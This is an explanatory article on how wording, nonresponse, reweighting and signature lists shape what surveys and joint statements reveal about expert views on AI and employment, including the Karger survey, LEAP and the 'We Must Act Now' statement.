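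### One belief, six questions

The effects described so far come from people reacting differently to similar questions. A person with consistent views can also seem optimistic in one poll and alarmed in another if the questions differ in substance.

Maya, a hypothetical labor economist, expects AI to eliminate 6% of today's American jobs by 2030. She expects new jobs to replace two-thirds of them, leaving a net loss of 2%. A pollster asks her, "Will AI reduce the number of US jobs by at least 5% by 2030, after counting new jobs?" She says no. Each question below changes one part of the pollster's question.

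| What changes | New question | Maya's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Will AI raise the US *unemployment rate* by at least five points by 2030? | No | She expects a rise of one point |
| Horizon | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs by at least 5% by *2040*, after counting new jobs? | Yes | She expects a net loss of 8% by then |
| Net or gross | Will AI eliminate at least 5% of today's US jobs by 2030, *not counting new jobs*? | Yes | She expects 6% |
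| "Could" or "will" | *Could* AI reduce the number of US jobs by at least 5% by 2030, after counting new jobs? | Yes | She sees a 15% chance |
| Condition | *If AI can do nearly all office work by 2028*, will it reduce the number of US jobs by at least 5% by 2030, after counting new jobs? | Yes | She would then expect a net loss of 7% |
| Threshold | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs by at least *1%* by 2030, after counting new jobs? | Yes | She expects 2% |

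If all 50 economists on a panel shared Maya's views, they would all reject the original claim and accept five of the six new ones. A journalist could then write "Economists dismiss fears of AI job losses" or "Economists agree AI will destroy jobs" without misreporting the votes.

Of these wording changes, using "could" makes answers the least informative, because an economist who sees a 1% chance and one who sees a 90% chance can both say yes. Asking for the probability would separate them. Combining several of these changes makes disagreement almost impossible. Hardly anyone could say no to "Could AI eliminate some jobs?", which gives no date, sets no minimum number of jobs, and ignores new jobs.

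The wording of a question can also change when its results are reported. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the results, stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. That turns an expected share of votes into a probability, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected.

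### Do charts and scenarios steer forecasters?

The charts and scenario descriptions that Karger and colleagues gave respondents may also have influenced the forecasts.

The most dramatic evidence that background material matters comes from an earlier study of human extinction risk, also led by Ezra Karger. As AI Impacts describes it, one group saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Because the study changed the examples and the answer format together, it can't show how much each contributed, and AI Impacts notes that researchers have seen this effect only once. The result is also a poor guide to forecasts of labor force participation, because most people have little feel for tiny probabilities,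 while economists know roughly what a participation rate of 60% means.

Showing past data makes sense because many respondents, particularly members of the public, don't know the current participation rate, and some confuse it with the share of adults who have jobs. Without a chart, their forecasts would partly reflect what they remember of past rates.

But no chart is entirely neutral. American labor force participation rose from about 59% around 1950 to just over 67% in 2000 and has fallen since. A chart that starts in 1950 shows that the rate can move a long way in either direction. One that starts in 2000 shows mostly decline, which may make a further fall seem more natural.

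Respondents' written explanations offer some evidence that the charts did not steer everyone strongly. Superforecasters were the only group to give past growth trends as their main reason, according to a passage from Karger and colleagues quoted in *Groupthink*, a critical blog post about the survey. If the charts had had a strong effect on everyone, other groups might have mentioned past trends more often. This evidence is weak because people do not always notice what influences them.

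Conditional forecasts would be hard to interpret without detailed scenario descriptions, but the labels "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" are harder to defend. *Groupthink* argues that AI able to review research literature like a graduate student by 2030 would be moderate progress, not slow. "Moderate" is also the middle of three options, and people who are unsure may choose the middle because it sounds reasonable. Some of the 47.4% probability that economists gave to moderate progress could come from its name and position. Calling the scenarios A, B and C and randomizing their order would remove most of this influence while keeping the useful descriptions.

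Randomly varying the charts would show whether they affect answers too, but 69 economists are too few to detect small effects. If their best guesses for participation in 2050 have a standard deviation of about five points, the averages of two random halves could easily differ by up to 2.4 points by chance. Testing the 401 members of the public would detect smaller effects, but they might react to charts more strongly than economists do.

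## How much does it matter who is invited and who replies?

Experiments on wording can show how a question's phrasing affects the people who reply, but not what the people who don't reply think. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 97% of the experts invited did not reply.

### From 4,866 invitations to 69 economists

Karger and colleagues report how many people they contacted, how many finished the survey and how many they kept.

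| | Contacted | Completed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | – | 90 | 69 |
| AI industry staff | – | 30 | 27 |
| AI policy researchers | – | 27 | 25 |
| All experts | 4,866 | 147 (3%) | 121 |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 (70%) | 38 |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 (29%) | 401 |

About 4% to 5% of the economists and policy researchers on the recruitment lists completed the survey, but only about 1.4% of the industry staff did. These rates are approximate because the lists contained some duplicates.

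The organizers dropped 26 experts who turned out not to meet their criteria. To qualify, an economist needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist at an organization in an OECD country, and either a post at a top-100 institution or a minimum number of citations.

To find economists who work on AI, they used citations, adjusted for each paper's age, to rank people who had written papers on AI and technological change, and invited about two-thirds of the top 300. They added speakers from events on AI and the economy held since 2022, and 636 people at the top 100 institutions who appeared to have published on the subject. They used a similar search to find economists who study growth and technology. A separate list of well-known economists contained every Nobel laureate in the field, every current and former member of the Clark Center's American panel, and 200 highly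 ranked authors at American institutions.

These lists favor influential researchers and people who like speaking about AI. Apart from the well-known names, they leave out anyone who has never published on AI, growth or technology, such as a specialist in unemployment insurance. "The median economist" in this survey is therefore the median of economists who work on those subjects. The organizers invited every member of the Clark Center's panel, but only two of the 69 came from the well-known group, so the results probably include hardly anyone from that panel.

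The economists who replied also differed from the full list of those invited:

| | Respondents | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 59% | 36% |
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| In North America | 35% | 55% |
| In Europe | 60% | 41% |
| No article in the top five economics journals | 63% | 44% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Well-known economists | 3% | 11% |

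The survey's length probably explains some of this, since eight hours of work at $100 an hour appeals more to a junior researcher than to a Nobel laureate. As a result, most of the economists who forecast the American labor market were in Europe.

### How reweighting moved the forecasts

Karger and colleagues corrected for two of these differences, experience and continent. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of the frame but 26% of the respondents, so each should get a weight of about 2.2 (57/26). Those with ten years or less made up 15% of the frame and 31% of the respondents, so each should get a weight of about 0.5. Raking adjusts the weights for experience, then for continent, and repeats both steps until the sample matches the frame on each. The economist with the largest final weight counted 13 times as much as the one with the smallest, and accounted for 6%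 of the group's total weight.

| Economists' median participation forecast | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, unconditional | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| 2030, rapid AI progress | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 2050, unconditional | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| 2050, rapid AI progress | 58.0% | 55.0% |

The paper calls the effect of reweighting "minimal" in one place and, for participation, "moderate-to-large" in another. The second description is more accurate. With the weights, the economists' forecast is that rapid progress would lower participation by 7 points from its February 2026 level of 62.0%. Without them, the forecast drop is 4 points. Reweighting is meant to measure what economists think now, and a three-point change in that is large. Karger and colleagues point out that the changes are small compared with the economists' 10th-to-90th percentile ranges, but those ranges describe uncertainty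 about the future.

The weights also affect comparisons between groups, because the organizers applied them only to economists. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the AI experts' unweighted median is 54.0%, which is one point below the economists' weighted median but four points below the economists' unweighted median. The apparent agreement between the two groups on this question therefore depends on the weighting.

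The weighted figures are still the better estimate for economists, since the sample was clearly too young and too European, though weighting makes them less precise. If experience and continent were unrelated, weights this uneven would make 69 economists about as informative as 40 in a sample that needed no weights.

Reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion among people on the same continent with the same amount of experience. Suppose veteran American economists who think AI is overhyped delete the invitation, while those who find AI fascinating accept. Giving more weight to those who accepted makes the sample look more like the frame but moves its opinions further from the frame's. This is non-response bias, which occurs when people who reply hold different views from people who don't.

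### How far the missing answers could move a result

Suppose that 3% of invited experts reply to a yes-or-no question and 60% of them say yes. Out of 1,000 people invited, 30 have replied and 18 have said yes. If the other 970 would all have said no, the share for the whole group is 1.8%. If they would all have said yes, it is 98.8%. In general, when a share r of the group replies and a share p of the replies are yes, the true share lies between

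r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of people who did not reply. The same 60% would therefore mean very different things at different response rates:

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues) | 2% | 99% |
| 70% (superforecasters in the same survey) | 42% | 72% |
| 91% (41 of 45 members of the Clark Center's panel in May 2026) | 55% | 64% |

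Nonresponse is a worse problem for a median, because if more than half of a group doesn't reply, the group's true median could be any number. The usual margin of error, which would be about 12 points either way for 69 randomly chosen economists, doesn't account for this, because it covers only chance differences in who is selected.

Nobody thinks that 970 silent experts all hold the same view. Further assumptions narrow the range, but readers have to decide whether they believe them:

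| Assumption | Share of the invited group that would say yes |
|---|---|
| None | 2–99% |
| One side was at most three times as likely to reply as the other | 33–82% |
| Silent experts differ from respondents by at most 20 points | 41–79% |
| One side was at most one and a half times as likely to reply | 50–69% |
| Silent experts think like respondents with the same experience and continent | A single figure |

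At the lower limit in the second row, 333 of 1,000 people would say yes and 667 would say no. If 5.4% of those who would say yes reply, and 1.8% of those who would say no, the organizers receive 18 yeses and 12 noes, so 60% of the replies are yes. The last row uses the assumption behind reweighting, which gives the most precise answer because it is the strongest assumption in the table.

Response rates have differed threefold between groups before. In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes an earlier survey about when AI would match humans in most professions. Among people invited from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can), 64% replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. These delegates supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which implies a response rate of about 22%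 among everyone else. They also typically predicted an earlier date than other respondents. The case is probably extreme because the delegates specialized in general AI, but it suggests that 33–82% is a more realistic range than 50–69% when a survey appeals mainly to enthusiasts.

For AI and jobs, the direction of the bias is uncertain. Economists who expect AI to matter have more reason to spend eight hours on the subject. If they are overrepresented, economists as a whole expect even less change than the respondents do. But economists who expect upheaval may be too busy studying it, or too tired of being asked, to reply.

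The organizers could find out by taking a random sample of people who ignored the invitation and offering them good pay to answer only the question about participation in 2050. If 80% replied, their answers would be more useful than sending another 1,000 invitations to the full survey.

### A second panel with different economists

The closest thing to such a check is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median economist put the probability of rapid AI progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, surveys the panel every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.

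Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from who took part or when they answered. The main survey began in October 2025, LEAP participants answered in February and early March 2026, and AI systems improved in between.

The difference in timing probably explains the smaller part of the gap between the two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. If news about AI had caused the gap between the two surveys, the gap should have been widest for superforecasters.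 But their median probability of rapid progress was 10% in the main survey and 15% in LEAP, a smaller gap than the economists'.

The two samples also differed in the kinds of economists they included. LEAP recruited leading economists of AI, who agreed to answer monthly surveys about AI for three years. In the main survey, only 24 of the 69 economists worked on AI, and 43 studied growth and technology more broadly. Comparing LEAP's economists with those 24 alone would be a fairer test.

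The difference hardly affected forecasts of work. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, yet their unconditional forecast for participation in 2050 was higher (60.0% compared with 58.3%). The table gives LEAP's medians for each group, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| LEAP, February 2026 | Chance of rapid progress | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
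|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 60.0% | 55.0% (47.0–60.4%) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 59.0% | 52.0% (44.4–60.0%) |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 59.3% | 50.0% (30.0–57.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 60.0% | 55.8% (50.0–60.0%) |
| General public | 20% | 60.5% | 60.0% (53.0–65.0%) |

The groups' unconditional forecasts lie within 1.5 points of one another, but their forecasts assuming rapid progress span ten points. In that scenario, a quarter of the computer scientists expected participation of 30% or less. The computer scientists also gave rapid progress one of the lowest probabilities, so people who doubt that it will happen may still expect drastic effects if it does.

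The mix of experts affects any result reported for "experts" as a whole. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the main survey but only 23% in LEAP. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists in both surveys gave the same median, but the median for all experts was 55.0% in the main survey and 52.0% in LEAP.

LEAP's experts also expected AI to spread through workplaces faster than the economists in the main survey did. In 2025 they forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The economists forecast 10.1%.

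The next surveys covered other subjects. Wave 9 was about catastrophic risks and cybercrime, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was more relevant to jobs. It asked when AI would outperform a highly skilled professional (better than nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The February forecasts remain the better guide to what the panel expects for employment, because the Wave 8 question was about what AI will be able to do.

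### Is the public more worried than the experts?

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Pew drew its 1,013 experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

LEAP found the opposite. In the rapid scenario, its members of the public expected participation of 60.0% in 2050, well above the forecast of any expert group. Both results can be right, because Pew asked only whether there would be fewer jobs, so people who expected a 1% loss gave the same answer as people who expected a 50% loss. The public may be more likely than experts to expect some loss, but less likely to expect a huge one. LEAP also asked about a specific scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, and experts may have taken that description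 more literally than the public did.

The people surveyed also differed. LEAP's public panel is made up of especially engaged volunteers, according to Wladawsky-Berger. In the main survey, members of the public spent hours forecasting economic statistics for $30 or $40. Few Americans would join such a panel or take such a survey, and those who would may follow AI news more closely than most.

An older comparison shows how much the choice of "non-experts" can matter. In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and about 500 readers of the news site The Conversation which of 70 occupations machines were likely to take over within two decades. An Oxford study had classified 37 of the 70 as at risk.

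| | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (average) | Year with a 50% chance that AI can do most professions |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI researchers | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Readers | 36.5 | 2039 |

Walsh's survey shows that AI researchers were more cautious than people who had just read about an AI victory. That is a much weaker finding than Walsh's conclusion that experts were more cautious than the public. The non-experts found the survey through an article about a computer that had just beaten top poker players. The same article introduced the Oxford study, and their median answer was 37, exactly that study's number. They were also unusually well educated and well paid, with 85% holding a degree.

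The experts and the readers disagreed most about the job of economist. Only 12% of the experts thought machines would take it over within 20 years, compared with 39% of the readers.

### What each kind of expert knows

Economists are familiar with the official statistics that surveys ask about, but their knowledge of earlier technologies helps less if AI does something new.

Few people who build AI study how a hospital or an insurance company reorganizes its work, so their inside knowledge helps more with forecasting AI's abilities than with forecasting employment.

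Superforecasters are good at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence. Most of those in the survey qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament on world events. Such tournaments reward forecasts about the near future, which is poor practice for making forecasts about 2050.

AI's progress is hard to predict, even over a few months. In Wave 8, the LEAP panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither group is clearly the better judge of where AI is heading.

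Where experts work could also affect their answers. Staff at AI companies often own shares that gain value if AI succeeds, which might lead them to expect powerful systems. They might also play down job losses, because public anger could bring regulation. If they had a strong tendency to do this, their job forecasts should be much milder than those of computer scientists elsewhere. LEAP's medians for the rapid scenario are 52.0% for AI experts and 50.0% for computer scientists, so any such effect appears small. The comparison is rough, because the AI experts include policy researchers and some of the computer scientists may work with AI companies. Academic economists may be cautious for a different reason, since a wild forecast can damage their reputation among colleagues more than a dull one.

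The effect of funding is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues and also supports work on the dangers of advanced AI. A funder with that interest might influence which scenarios a survey includes, and economists who dislike the funder might decline to take part. The economists who replied expected the economy to stay close to its past trends, so the results don't look like an attempt to cause alarm, but they don't show who refused to take part.

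### What open canvassings are good for

Elon University in North Carolina has used a much looser method to collect experts' views on digital technology since 2005. For its latest canvassing, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, the university invited more than 4,000 people, including executives, philosophers, officials and graduate students. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 386 of them answered at least some of the questions. The center calls the canvassing "non-scientific" and the sample "non-random".

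Dividing 386 by 4,000 gives an apparent response rate of almost 10%, three times that of Karger and colleagues. But invitees could pass the link on, so some of the 386 may never have been on the list. Without a fixed list, researchers can't calculate a true response rate or compare those who answered with those who did not.

Of the 330 to 360 people who answered the question, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. A headline could misreport this as "82% of experts", which would include people who didn't answer. Those who did had been invited to write about how people can cope with AI, a subject that probably appeals most to those who expect big changes.

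The essays are the main product, and more than 200 people wrote one that addressed the question. They can contain ideas that survey designers would not have thought to offer as answers. Nirit Cohen, a consultant on the future of work, argued that people will need help to separate their self-esteem from the tasks they perform. A forecast of labor force participation does not measure harm to self-esteem, because someone can keep a job and still lose pride in it. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about using AI, 26% said they had used an AI model to some extent, so the wording of some essays may not be entirely the expert's own.

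A canvassing can therefore show that at least one informed person holds a view, and why. To learn how many economists agree with Cohen, a researcher would have to turn her argument into a question and ask a sample of economists drawn from a known list.

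## What does a signed joint statement show about its signers' beliefs?

People asked to support a joint statement can only sign it or stay silent. The best-known recent example about AI and work is "We Must Act Now", which a group of economists released on July 13, 2026. It is four sentences long, and Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reprinted it in full.

### From 200 names to nearly 2,000

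Four economists organized the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR. Korinek is on leave from his university and heads a team at Anthropic that studies the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

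The first list of signers had more than 200 names. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted 16 Nobel laureates among them, while Reuters counted 15 in *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), carried by BNN Bloomberg. The Decoder names Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Ethier's *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn* (2026) reports that forty of the first signers were business school professors. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*, though Silicon Canals points out that their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

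Within days, Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 endorsements, and Axios reported that the number was approaching 2,000. This almost ninefold growth in less than a week mostly shows how fast the news spread, since few people change their minds about AI that quickly.

### What the words commit a signer to

The statement mixes claims about what is possible with recommendations about what to do.

| Words in the statement | Type of claim | What a signer has to accept |
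|---|---|---|
| "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" | Possibility | The chance is not negligible |
| "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy" | Possibility | The same, if AI does become that powerful |
| "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" | Possibility | The change could be this large and this fast |
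| "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards" | Possibility | Either could happen, or both |
| "must act now to understand the economics of transformative AI" | Recommendation | Research is urgent |
| "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed" | Recommendation | Today's institutions are not enough |
| "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" | Recommendation | Somebody can steer AI, and should |

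Events could not refute any of the possibilities in the statement. If AI stalls next year and nobody has lost a job to it by 2036, it will still have been true in 2026 that AI "may" advance and "could" displace workers. The statement also gives no threshold for "large-scale". Displacement excludes new jobs, so even the eight economists who said in the Wall Street Journal's survey a month earlier that they expected no net change in jobs could have signed without contradicting themselves.

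The chance of displacement that a signer has in mind can be very low, because the statement gets to displacement in three steps. AI may become radically more powerful, this could transform the economy, and the transformation could displace workers. Nadia and Oscar are two hypothetical economists who accept every step:

| | Nadia | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI becomes radically more powerful | 30% | 90% |
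| Chance that this transforms the economy | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the transformation displaces workers on a large scale | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of all three | 1.2% | 73% |

Both can sign. Nadia's overall figure may be somewhat higher than 1.2%, since AI could also displace many workers without transforming the whole economy.

The words "must act now" raise the minimum probability of displacement that a signature implies a little, since someone who put it at one in a million would hardly call for urgent preparation. But preparing is worthwhile if the probability is higher than the cost divided by the harm it would prevent. If better employment data cost $100 million and would prevent $20 billion of harm in a wave of displacement, they are worth buying at any probability above 0.5%. A $5 billion retraining program with the same benefit is worth it only above 25%. According to Platformer,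 Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data are among his highest priorities, and an economist who wants only better data could sign while thinking displacement very unlikely. Since the statement names no action, readers can't infer from a signature how likely the signer thinks displacement is.

The signers seem to hold different views. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote separately that it is "highly plausible that AI will drastically transform our economies", according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026). The Next Web reports that Daron Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its boosters claim. Bengio's view is stronger than the statement he signed, while Acemoglu's is probably closer to the cautious end of what the statement allows.

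### Why the count has no denominator

A signature shows only that the signer accepted the text or found it close enough. Many signatures together can also refute some claims, such as that serious economists are unconcerned about AI or that only one political side is concerned. Axios lists both Krugman, on the left, and Tyler Cowen, on the right, as signers.

The number of signatures can't show how common the view is. These two invented professions, each with 10,000 economists, produce identical lists:

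| | Profession A | Profession B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all economists who accept the text | 90% | 10% |
| Economists invited to sign | 400 | 2,500 |
| Accept the text and sign | 200 | 200 |
| Accept the text but do not sign | 160 | 50 |
| Reject the text and do not sign | 40 | 2,250 |

The public sees only the 200 names. The organizers in Profession B had to send more invitations, but they could have avoided the extra ones by writing mainly to people they expected to agree.

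The limits for surveys with missing answers also apply to joint statements. Everyone who "replies" says yes, so the lower limit on support is the share of the group that signed, and the upper limit is 100%. With 200 signers out of 10,000 economists, support could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. With 2,000 signers, the range would be 20% to 100%, provided that all the new signers are economists. More signatures can raise the lower limit, but the upper limit stays at 100% because nobody can sign against the statement.

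A list of signatures also doesn't record strength of belief, unlike the Clark Center's confidence ratings, so enthusiastic and reluctant signers count the same. Business Today (2026) nevertheless described the signatures as showing "an unusually broad consensus" that governments need to prepare now. The signers are broad in the sense that they are varied, but a varied group need not include a majority of economists.

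### What a missing name can mean

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) explains that he declined a friend's request to sign mainly because the statement calls for action without naming any. He expected the organizers to publish specific policies later, and feared that the public would associate him with those policies because few people would check who had signed which text. He also thinks that steering AI toward helping workers is practically impossible, because inventors can't foresee how businesses will use a general-purpose technology. But Smith grants that AI "might eventually be a big job-destroyer", so his refusal to sign doesn't mean he rules out large-scale displacement.

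Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, also said no. In place of a signature, McAfee (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, gave a verdict on each clause:

- He agreed that AI may become radically more powerful, and would have used a stronger verb.
- He agreed that it could transform the economy, again finding "could" too timid, but did not believe in an unprecedented transformation by 2030.
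- He disliked the order of risks and benefits, since most economists think the benefits of new technology outweigh its drawbacks.
- He strongly supported the call to understand the economics of AI.
- He rejected the call to build institutions that steer it, because existing ones may be enough and new ones may do harm.

McAfee did not sign the statement, although he is more certain about AI's power and its effect on the economy than the text requires. He published his own version, which replaces "steer" with a call to build the ability to respond quickly. Inviting people to sign that version too would not amount to a vote, because someone could sign both texts or neither. If one had 2,000 names and the other had 500, that would not mean that 80% of economists preferred the first.

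Some people who did not sign were never asked. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, republished Smith's essay and added that nobody had asked him to sign, though he might have. He objected to some of the wording, including the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks later waves of change have dwarfed. The Next Web treats a missing name as dissent. It introduces Torsten Slok of Apollo with the words "Not everyone is sold," notes that he did not sign, and cites his argument that measures of AI exposure disagree. Lichtenberg reported that Slok had published that argument about a week before the statement came out, so it can't have been a reply. The Next Web does not mention whether anyone invited him to sign.

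### The case for a vague text

Axios attributes the statement's broad support to its "tight and vague" text. That wording suited the organizers' purpose. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, which doesn't require them to agree on a forecast. Korinek argued in the organizers' release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". If he is right, a statement delayed until Bengio and Acemoglu agreed about speed would come too late to be useful. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on a different letter, praises that letter's drafters for taking the same approach. They asked only for preparation, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

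A signature on a vague statement reveals little about what the signer believes. Suppose 20% of economists expect AI to displace workers on a large scale, and that 60% of them would sign a vague statement, as would 40% of other economists. The chance that a given signer expects large-scale displacement is then 27% (0.12 / 0.44), only slightly above the 20% for economists in general. Now suppose the statement declared that AI *will* displace workers on a large scale, and that 50% of those who expect this would sign it, along with 2% of the rest. Far fewer economists would sign, but the chance that a given signer expects large-scale displacement would rise to 86% (0.10 / 0.116).

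Readers can also take a stronger message from a vague text than its words support. The political scientist Dave Karpf, quoted in a comment below DeLong's post, argued that hardly any academic economist could disagree with the statement, and that its force comes from its title combined with the names of laureates. The title contains "must" but neither "may" nor "could". *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* called the text "unobjectionable" but predicted that politicians would ignore its caveats and hear only the urgency.

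Organizers sometimes also have to change the text to win broad support, which complicates the claim that skeptics have changed their minds. Brynjolfsson saw "a notable change in the profession", and The Next Web considered the signatures of Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson the most interesting part of the story. But Acemoglu wrote, in a passage that Smith quotes, that he could not have signed the first version and that he helped revise it. He especially liked the ending about steering AI, a cause he has promoted for over a decade. Because the revisions brought the text closer to his views, his signature alone is weak evidence that he came to agree with the organizers. His remark that recent advances have made him more worried is better evidence, because it directly describes a change of mind.

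### What signers of the pause letter actually thought

The simplest way to learn why people signed something is to ask them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It gained over 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted the first 100 signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signers in person or remotely.

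Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have an impact because of who else was signing. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. These signers wanted to slow the race between companies, give cautious developers an excuse, prompt regulators to act or get the public's attention.

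Most of the signers interviewed were uneasy about job displacement, but they expected different outcomes. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, predicted that some jobs would vanish and "all sorts of new niches" would open up, so it would be wrong to count his signature as a forecast of mass unemployment. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, doubted that society could retrain people fast enough and feared unrest. A drastic demand can also rest on a small probability. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

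The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. Signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who agreed with every word and had less to add. The interviews therefore show that some signers rejected the text, but not what share did. This weakens even the lower limit on support, which assumes that everyone who signs accepts the statement.

The lesson applies only partly to "We Must Act Now". The pause letter contained a specific demand, which gave its signers more to disagree with. Fewer people probably rejected most of the 2026 statement and signed it anyway, but because its requests are so limited, people could sign it for an even wider range of reasons. Signatures also stay on a list after signers change their minds. McAfee wonders how many of the pause letter's first signers still think it was a good idea.

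### A more informative sign-up form

Organizers could learn much more from the same people with a few changes.

Organizers of a joint statement should keep a list of everyone they invite to sign, so that readers can be told the range of possible support among those invited. Suppose they invite 400 economists, of whom 200 sign, 60 refuse because they disagree and 140 never reply. If the signers accept the text, its support among those invited is between 50% (200 / 400, if none of the 140 accept it) and 85% (340 / 400, if all of them do). Organizers could publish these totals without naming anyone who refused. They should list people who sign without an invitation separately, because the calculation covers only those invited.

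Joint statements should let signers vote on each clause. McAfee's essay comes close to such a vote. If all the signers had voted this way, readers would know whether the call to steer AI, which drew the most criticism, had as much support as the call to study it.

Organizers could ask each signer for a probability. The question has to be exact, such as "What is the chance that AI eliminates at least 10% of today's American jobs by July 2036, not counting new jobs?" Nadia and Oscar would give very different answers. Organizers could publish the distribution without names, so that no laureate has to defend a number in public.

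Struckman and Kupiec asked signers of the pause letter to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the letter reflected their own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. The last two questions need to be separate because someone can want a pause and be sure it won't happen.

Organizers have a reason not to ask signers for such details, because a split vote on steering AI would have made a weaker headline than the signatures of 16 laureates. They could avoid this problem by sending the questions after the launch, but the answers would still show only what signers think. To find out what other economists think, the Clark Center could ask its panel members whether they agree or disagree with each clause.

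## How can published quotes be turned into comparable data?

Unlike the signers of a joint statement, people choose their own words in interviews, essays and speeches, so two remarks about AI and jobs rarely answer the same question. Researchers can still compare the remarks if they collect them by fixed rules and then use written rules to categorize what each one claims, which is called stance coding.

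### Choose the people before the quotes

A researcher should fix the list of people before looking at what any of them said. The list could be the 45 members of the Clark Center's American panel, or the chief executives of the 20 largest AI companies. A list built by searching for "economist warns AI jobs" would mostly contain people who warn.

The next step is to run the same search for everyone. For example, researchers might look up each name with "AI" and "jobs" in one news database and on the person's own website, over the same 12 months, and read the first 50 results. Without such a rule, researchers will probably search longer for famous people, or stop as soon as they find the view they expected.

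If the search finds no relevant statement from someone on the list, the researcher should record "nothing found" for that person. Suppose a list has 100 economists, the search finds relevant statements from 40 of them, and 30 of those expect net job losses. If the researcher left out the other 60, readers would see only that 75% expect net losses. The true share of the list could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 60 expect net losses, to 90%, if all of them do.

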